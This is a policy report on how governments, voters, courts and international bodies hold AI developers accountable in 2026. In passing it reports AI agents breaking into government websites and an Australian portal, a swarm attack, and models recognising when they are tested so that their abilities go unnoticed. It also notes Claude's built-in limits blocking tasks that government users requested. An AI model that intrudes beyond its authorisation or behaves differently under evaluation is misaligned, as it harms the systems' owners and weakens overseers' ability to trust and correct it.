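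In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority concluded that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

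There is a good case for letting suppliers set limits. A term allowing "any lawful use" restrains the military only as much as the law does, and American law has gaps. No statute clearly bans autonomous weapons, for example, and agencies have bought data about Americans from brokers without a warrant. A developer may also know better than a general when its model is unreliable. Anthropic's refusal also helped accountability by showing the public what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do.

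The objection is that nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth answers to an elected president and to a Congress that can cut his budget, while the public has no part in choosing the board that Amodei answers to. If one company may forbid the use of its models in autonomous weapons, another may forbid their use to help an ally that its founders dislike. A restriction could also stop a model from working in the middle of an operation, when soldiers' lives depend on it.

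The objection is a persuasive argument about who should make military policy, but it does not justify punishing a supplier that declines to sell on the government's terms. Lin drew this distinction. Suppliers' limits are also a weak check in practice, because a rival can replace a supplier within hours and a company can change its own terms. Congress could settle the matter by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

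### Can a government regulate companies it depends on?

The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude even after declaring it a risk. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. A buyer that cannot evaluate a model this way has to trust its supplier's word about what the model will do.

A government that depends on a company's AI can also end up defending that company. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration backed Elon Musk's side in a federal lawsuit over one of his data centres, and cited the military's use of his AI in strikes on Iran. People who object to a data centre near their homes may then have to argue against claims about national security.

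Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out the irony that the government had declined to regulate frontier developers, yet depended on the judgment of a company it was openly fighting. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and no regulator could have required that decision.

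Governments also have some power over the companies. Losing the government's business can cost a developer a great deal, and the Pentagon can reduce its dependence by buying from several developers. A government can sometimes regulate a company it depends on. The United States relies on Boeing for military aircraft, but its aviation regulator still grounded the 737 MAX airliner in 2019, later than many other countries did.

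The aviation regulator is separate from the Pentagon, which buys Boeing's warplanes. The federal government has no such separation for frontier AI. Under Trump's voluntary review, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, one of the developers' most important customers.

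## Can voters and legislatures change what AI companies do?

Voters can punish a government directly, but they can influence an AI company only through the legislators they elect. Enough voters have to care how companies develop AI and take it into account when they vote. Legislators then have to pass a law or question the company, and the company has to change its conduct as a result. Nearly all frontier developers are American, so the biggest test of this process so far was the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

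### What Americans want

In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly in the US, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Another 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

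*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could call every goal important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, so the answers don't show how much innovation people would give up for more control. The interviews also took place in the same few days as the disclosures about OpenAI's agents and government websites, which may have made people more worried than usual.

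*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. But the same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The question's wording was not neutral, and the poll was conducted for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator whom the AI industry had helped to defeat.

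Even voters who care about AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Pollsters got very different answers about AI's role in the result depending on what they asked.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
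|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US | AI: 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | AI: 1% |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% |

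Voters who can name only one issue will probably choose the cost of living, but the same voters can tell an exit pollster that data centres mattered too. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that voters mainly worry about data centres raising electricity prices, so the exit polls are weak evidence of what voters think about training or testing AI models.

In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expected AI to play a small but meaningful part in the election by feeding wider worries about corruption, jobs and bills. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Reason gives data centres more weight, but concedes that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't.

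Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records in favour of accelerating AI. That count means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, especially since the average Republican in Congress leaned towards supporting data centres by Newsweek's scores.

Fear of losing can change what politicians do before anyone votes. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The Texas governor still lost, and Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). In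 Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier featured his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign advertisements.

### Voters can stop a building

Voters had their most direct influence through 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported construction, according to Mills. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes the examples of Edgewater, Florida, which put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which set conditions on tax breaks for data centre companies.

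These votes come close to meeting all four conditions for political accountability. Residents know which company wants to build and where, can ask how much water and power the project will use, and can refuse before construction starts. They have this power because American law lets local governments control land use, but no American law requires a permit to train a model. A company that cannot build in Edgewater can train its model in another state and sell it to people in Edgewater, who had no vote on how the model treats a suicidal teenager or on who tests it before release.

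Enough local refusals to host data centres could still affect models indirectly. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Scarcer computing power would probably make training slower and more expensive, but AI companies would still decide which models to train and how carefully to test them.

### Campaign money

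AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants binding safety rules. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attack candidates they consider too close to the industry.

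| Group | Main sources of money | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

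Gage (2026), who compiled these results in *The AI Factions*, warns that most of the 11 defeated targets were Republicans in a terrible year for their party, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Gage, using a different tracker, puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Either total is about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on all House and Senate races (Semblen, *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, 2026).

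The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups had already begun to change tactics because of opposition in both parties. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

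### Capture or representation?

Critics see the spending as an attempt at capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the industry's groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. The spending can help block state rules even if it elects nobody, because a state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said in Newsweek's webinar that AI companies invite regulation but hope for very little of it.

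The companies can answer that they are entitled to argue about laws that would bind them, and that they know things about AI that legislators need to hear. Super PACs have to name their donors. In 2026, voters heard from both sides and rejected many of the industry's candidates. The side that wanted stricter rules also spent more.

However, much of that side's money came from Anthropic, which is also a frontier developer. Trump's adviser David Sacks has accused the company of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. Whether or not he is right, the two largest networks both depended on people who build AI or invest in it, while workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, such as truck drivers, can vote but cannot give $25 million.

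The election results count against the strongest version of the capture argument, at least where voters are paying attention. Capture is more likely in lobbying, which few voters follow. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Both Trump's June order on reviewing new models and New York's RAISE Act became weaker before they were final. The objections to the stricter versions may have been sound, but voters had little chance to judge them.

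### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which will let them challenge the administration through investigations, spending negotiations and legislation (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said before the election that his party would call the heads of AI companies before Congress.

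Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment, or OpenAI's records of the warnings it received in May and June. It could publish much of what it obtained, so the public would no longer depend entirely on the companies' own disclosures. If a company refused to comply with a subpoena, Congress could ask the Justice Department to prosecute it for contempt, but the department answers to Trump. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply, which may take months.

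Executives have to explain themselves at hearings, but Congress has often failed to pass a law afterwards. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and Congress has not created such a licence. A House subcommittee investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google questioned their chief executives in 2020 and collected more than a million documents, but the most important bills that followed never reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

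Passing an AI law will be harder than holding hearings. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. But Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On Hashim's numbers, Democrats would need this many Republicans:

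Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

House: 290 − 261 = 29

Hashim still expects a strong law in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because the defeat was so severe. Some Republicans also want to act. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer (2026), who was Trump's first press secretary, urges his party to write the White House Accord into law. Such a law wouldn't have much effect unless Congress added penalties.

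Hashim's timetable looks optimistic because the current Congress could not agree on weaker bills. But Ted Cruz, who blocked Mark Warner's AI Safety Board, will lose his committee chairmanship, and Democratic leaders will be able to schedule a vote that one senator cannot stop.

Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The polls show that voters want guardrails, but not that most of them voted for that reason. But she has a good argument for hurrying. Voters angry about the July break-ins had to wait until November to vote, the winners don't take office until January, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

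### Asking the public how a model should behave

Some companies have tried to consult the public without waiting for legislatures. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for now. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others.

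In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose principles and vote on one another's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. This list overlapped by about half with the company's own. Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias.

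The experiment showed that a company can turn public opinion into training instructions, but Anthropic never adopted the public's constitution for a commercial model. It did use one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, for the Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which it wrote itself and did not put to a public vote.

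These programmes are consultation in Bovens's sense, because participants could not question the company afterwards or penalise it for ignoring them. The companies also chose the questions. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have treated a public vote on how a model behaves as binding.

### People without a vote

Most people who use American AI models cannot vote in American elections. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly twice the population of the United States, so at least about half of them lived abroad. US law also bars foreign citizens living abroad from giving money to American campaigns, while American AI companies and their executives can spend millions on elections.

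American voters may protect foreigners by accident. If Congress made developers keep their AI agents under control, Australians would benefit as much as Texans. But the two groups' interests can conflict. Most Americans want their government to protect American workers, and a law that did so might leave companies free to replace call centre staff in Manila. A member of Congress would lose no votes by ignoring those workers.

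Many people in the United States cannot vote either, including the teenagers whose deaths led to lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. But their parents can vote, and eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over harm to young users. If a child in Nairobi were harmed in the same way, the family could not vote for those attorneys general or for members of the Congress that may question OpenAI's chief executive next year.

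## Who oversees AI in other countries and across borders?

People abroad who have no vote in American elections can turn to their own governments. A foreign government has little say in how a company in California trains a model, but it can block the product within its borders. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Both restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

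When a country blocks an AI product, its own citizens and businesses lose access to it. Blocking also cannot keep out an agent that breaks in through the internet, as one of OpenAI's did at an Australian statistics portal.

### China's control over developers

In China, a company needs clearance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The process has several steps:

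1. The company tests the model. The standard that officials use covers 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and breach of copyright. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.
2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials can put their own questions to the model before they pass the file to Beijing.
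3. It enters the algorithm in a government registry within ten working days of launch and explains what the algorithm is for.
4. It labels what the model produces. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video have needed a label that people can see or hear, and files need a hidden one in their metadata.
5. Once the service is running, the company must stop illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

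Officially this is a registration scheme, but it works much like a licence because companies wait for approval before they launch. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

Newer rules cover more than forbidden speech. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists measures on human-like chatbots from April 2026 and guidance on AI agents from May. An early draft of the chatbot measures would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user mentioned suicide. A voluntary framework from September 2025 also discusses loss of control over AI.

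China's generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public on the mainland. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous prototype without registering it. They also don't protect foreigners who download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves.

The state can punish companies severely. In 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, and a year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, over its handling of data. The CAC kept some of its findings secret on grounds of national security.

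For AI services offered to the public, China has an identifiable actor to hold responsible, a well-informed regulator and serious consequences, but no oversight body that the public can influence. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Citizens vote directly only for the lowest levels of the people's congresses, and the party controls who can stand, so they cannot remove the people who set the CAC's priorities.

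Public opinion still has some effect in China. The CAC published its generative AI rules in draft in April 2023, and after objections from companies and scholars it dropped a demand that developers guarantee the truth of their training data. In Bovens's terms, this was consultation rather than accountability. Some of the content rules work against accountability, because a chatbot that has to refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square makes it harder for Chinese citizens to judge their government.

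### Britain and South Korea

Britain's elected government has very little control over AI developers. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, has tested frontier models since 2023. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems, according to Qiao and colleagues. Companies voluntarily give the institute access, often before a release, but it cannot delay or forbid the release, whatever it finds.

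The institute can still embarrass a company, as its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 did. Unlike METR, it also has a link to voters, through a minister who has to answer for it in Parliament. But if a minister learned that a model was dangerous, there would be no AI law they could use to stop it. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2026, Qiao and colleagues credited Britain with evaluations but listed no such law.

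One plausible argument for this arrangement is that companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, but a company with something to hide can also refuse to show them anything.

Other British regulators have power over particular uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine an online service up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Online Safety Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X over sexual images people had made with Grok.

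South Korea has gone further than Britain with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and loan decisions. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about the same threshold as California's, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea so officials know whom to question.

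The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Anthropic earned that much about every nine seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the penalties remain untested.

South Korean voters can replace the government that enforces the country's AI act, while Chinese citizens cannot vote out theirs. But South Korea's government can impose only trivial fines under the act, while China's can shut a Chinese company out of its home market.

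Weak enforcement is common elsewhere too. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most had set up institutions, but they did worse at testing models and verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment comes from a Chinese-led programme with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and it leaves out military AI. Its finding on incident reporting is consistent with events in 2026, when several governments learned about break-ins from companies or researchers months after they happened.

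### International bodies

Governments have created many international bodies for AI since 2023, but none of them can order a company to do anything.

| Body | Who belongs | What it may do | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assess evidence and publish reports | Nobody |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | Discuss policy and publish a summary | Nobody |
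| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Review how its members carry out their duties | It binds states that ratify, without penalties |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Publish companies' answers to a questionnaire | Nobody |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Test models jointly and agree on methods | Nobody |
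| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Issue declarations and announce pledges | Nobody |

The UN panel comes closest to an investigator, as its brief on the Hugging Face attack showed. But the General Assembly gave it no right to demand documents, limited it to non-military AI and told it not to prescribe policy. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour. Only Paraguay and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against.

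The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. It gives countries without AI companies a place to question countries that have them. A delegate from Kenya, for example, can ask an American official why a chatbot is less safe in Swahili, but the official does not have to answer, and the company that made the chatbot does not have to attend.

Only the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights creates binding law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU. Signing alone does not bind a state to the convention, which takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It had not met that threshold by the end of 2025.

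A state that ratifies the convention must apply it to its public authorities, but can choose other ways to deal with risks from private companies. Its government then reports to a conference of the other members, which can discuss the report but cannot fine anyone. A person harmed by an AI system would have to use national courts.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, relies on AI companies to report on their own conduct. In 2023 it agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published companies' answers to questions about how they follow the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 20 organisations to answer, while Meta and xAI were not. The answers make it easier to compare companies, but the OECD does not check whether they are true.

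The network of government institutes includes the British and American testing bodies, but China was not a founding member. Members have run joint tests of AI agents. Shared methods could eventually let one country rely on another's results, which would help governments that cannot afford their own laboratory. But the network has no more power over a company than its members have at home.

World leaders have also met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the largest developers published them, but no one is responsible for penalising companies that break the promise. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration.

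The summits also produced the *International AI Safety Report*. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, including China, advised on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a useful common record of the evidence but, like the UN panel, makes no policy recommendations. The second edition found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

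China is leading the creation of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI. It and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Qiao and colleagues. Asia Times reported that the other members are mainly poorer countries. Membership may give these governments more influence than they have at the G7, where they have no seat, but it gives them no evident power over OpenAI or Google.

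### What the United States and China have agreed

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between their governments could matter more than any of these bodies. The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed to start official talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the talks opened in September as part of trade negotiations.

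At those talks, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. He kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both governments confirmed the plan for an alert channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold regular talks on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report.

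On 26 September, Trump rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also refused to slow American development. Two days later China's foreign ministry said it would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

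The talks continued after Trump's refusal. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not explain what they would require (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

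The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it requires very little of either army, since a human reportedly made the final decision in the Minab strike too.

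The alert channel is potentially more useful, because a country under attack from a runaway agent might otherwise suspect its rival of launching the attack deliberately. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to talk regularly before an emergency. But public statements do not specify who would answer the line or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

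American officials might also have nothing to pass on, because no federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. The channel would inform governments but would not require either one to inform its own public, let alone people in other countries.

The relationship could easily get worse. New American restrictions on AI chips were straining it the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

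### When an incident crosses a border

A warning helps only if the people who receive it know what to do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies plan carefully to prevent disasters but hardly plan at all for responding to one together. Their safety frameworks rarely specify what a cloud provider, a hospital or a regulator should do if prevention fails, so these organisations would be discussing the most important questions for the first time during a crisis.

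Mengesha writes about gaps between organisations in general, but national borders make them wider. Suppose an American developer's agent, running on rented computers in Ireland, gets into a Brazilian hospital's records on a Saturday night. Several parties could do something about it:

- The hospital can disconnect its systems, but it may not know where the attack is coming from.
- Brazil's authorities can investigate, but they have no direct power over computers in Ireland or staff in California.
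- The cloud provider can cut the agent off, but it may hesitate to shut down a large customer on the word of a stranger.
- The developer can stop the agent at once if the right person knows about it. In OpenAI's case, an alert reached the staff on call in June, and they let the test continue.

Even if each party followed its own plan, the hospital might still wait until Monday for a call. The narrow reporting rules in California and the EU might not help either.

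Mengesha thinks such gaps persist because a company that pays for drills and standby staff bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. The company also gives up some freedom to decide later, since others can see from a published plan when it has failed to act. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the threshold for disaster lay contributed too little to avoid it, even when they preferred to cooperate.

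He proposes a registry of plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what they would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority would then look for plans that conflict and tasks that nobody has taken on. Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

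A registry could show before an attack that nobody was responsible for calling the Brazilian hospital. But someone would have to run it across borders, and governments may be unwilling to show foreign rivals how they would respond to an attack. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans. That makes sense for security, but the public would then have to trust that the plans were adequate.

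In other fields, international rules require governments to report dangers that could cross borders. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a treaty that requires a country to notify others at once if a nuclear accident may affect them. The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. No comparable rule required the United States to tell Australia about the OpenAI agent in its statistics portal.

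### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much stronger powers than any international AI body. In 2023, Sam Altman suggested a similar agency for superintelligence. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. In most countries they can also visit undeclared sites at short notice.

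If the figures do not add up, the agency's board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. The agency therefore has information and a way to seek penalties, although its inspectors cannot force their way into a building.

The IAEA's powers are narrower than people often assume. They exist to stop countries from secretly making nuclear bombs. The agency cannot close an unsafe power station, because its safety standards are advisory and national regulators enforce their own rules. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept full inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

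Inspectors of AI would face several problems that nuclear inspectors do not:

- **Copying.** Uranium is hard to make and leaves traces. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive in a coat pocket. A thief can copy it without removing anything.
- **Measurement.** The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. No such figure exists for AI. Inspectors would have to test what a model can do, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.
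- **Purpose.** Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The same AI model can repair a bank's software and break into it.
- **Secrecy.** An inspector who learns how a company trained its model has learned something a rival would pay for. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence partly for this reason, and Washington would be even less willing to show such evidence to a team that included Chinese officials.

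The computers used to train AI models are easier to find than the models themselves. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor how a site uses them. But it would be hard to tell from outside whether a data centre was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and a model that has already been copied to another site needs far less hardware to run than it took to train.

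An inspectorate would also need the consent of the countries it inspected, above all the United States and China. If it worked like the IAEA, it would answer to governments, so citizens could influence it through elections in the United States and South Korea but not in China. It might also start with too little power. The IAEA gained broader access to undeclared sites only after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from the agency's inspectors.

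## Who answers for effects that no single company causes?

Suppose half the pharmacies in a region close over ten years because people now ask chatbots about their medicines. Several companies made the chatbots, all obeyed the law, and none of the answers was wrong. A court hearing a claim against one company would normally ask whether the pharmacies would have survived without its chatbot. They probably would have closed anyway, because people would have used a rival's chatbot.

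Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, since nobody could tell which firm had made which pills. But those women said the drug was dangerous, whereas in the pharmacy example each company only offered people something they preferred.

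Regulators who examine companies separately have a similar difficulty. The EU's AI Act, for example, assesses systemic risk one model at a time. Suppose a regulator accepts ten models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a major accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is much higher:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Each developer can defend its own 1 per cent, but nobody has to defend the total.

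### Why no company slows down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, though he did not ask for a halt.

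*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company can slow only itself. If it pauses while the others continue, it may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Senior employees of several developers had signed a statement in July that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

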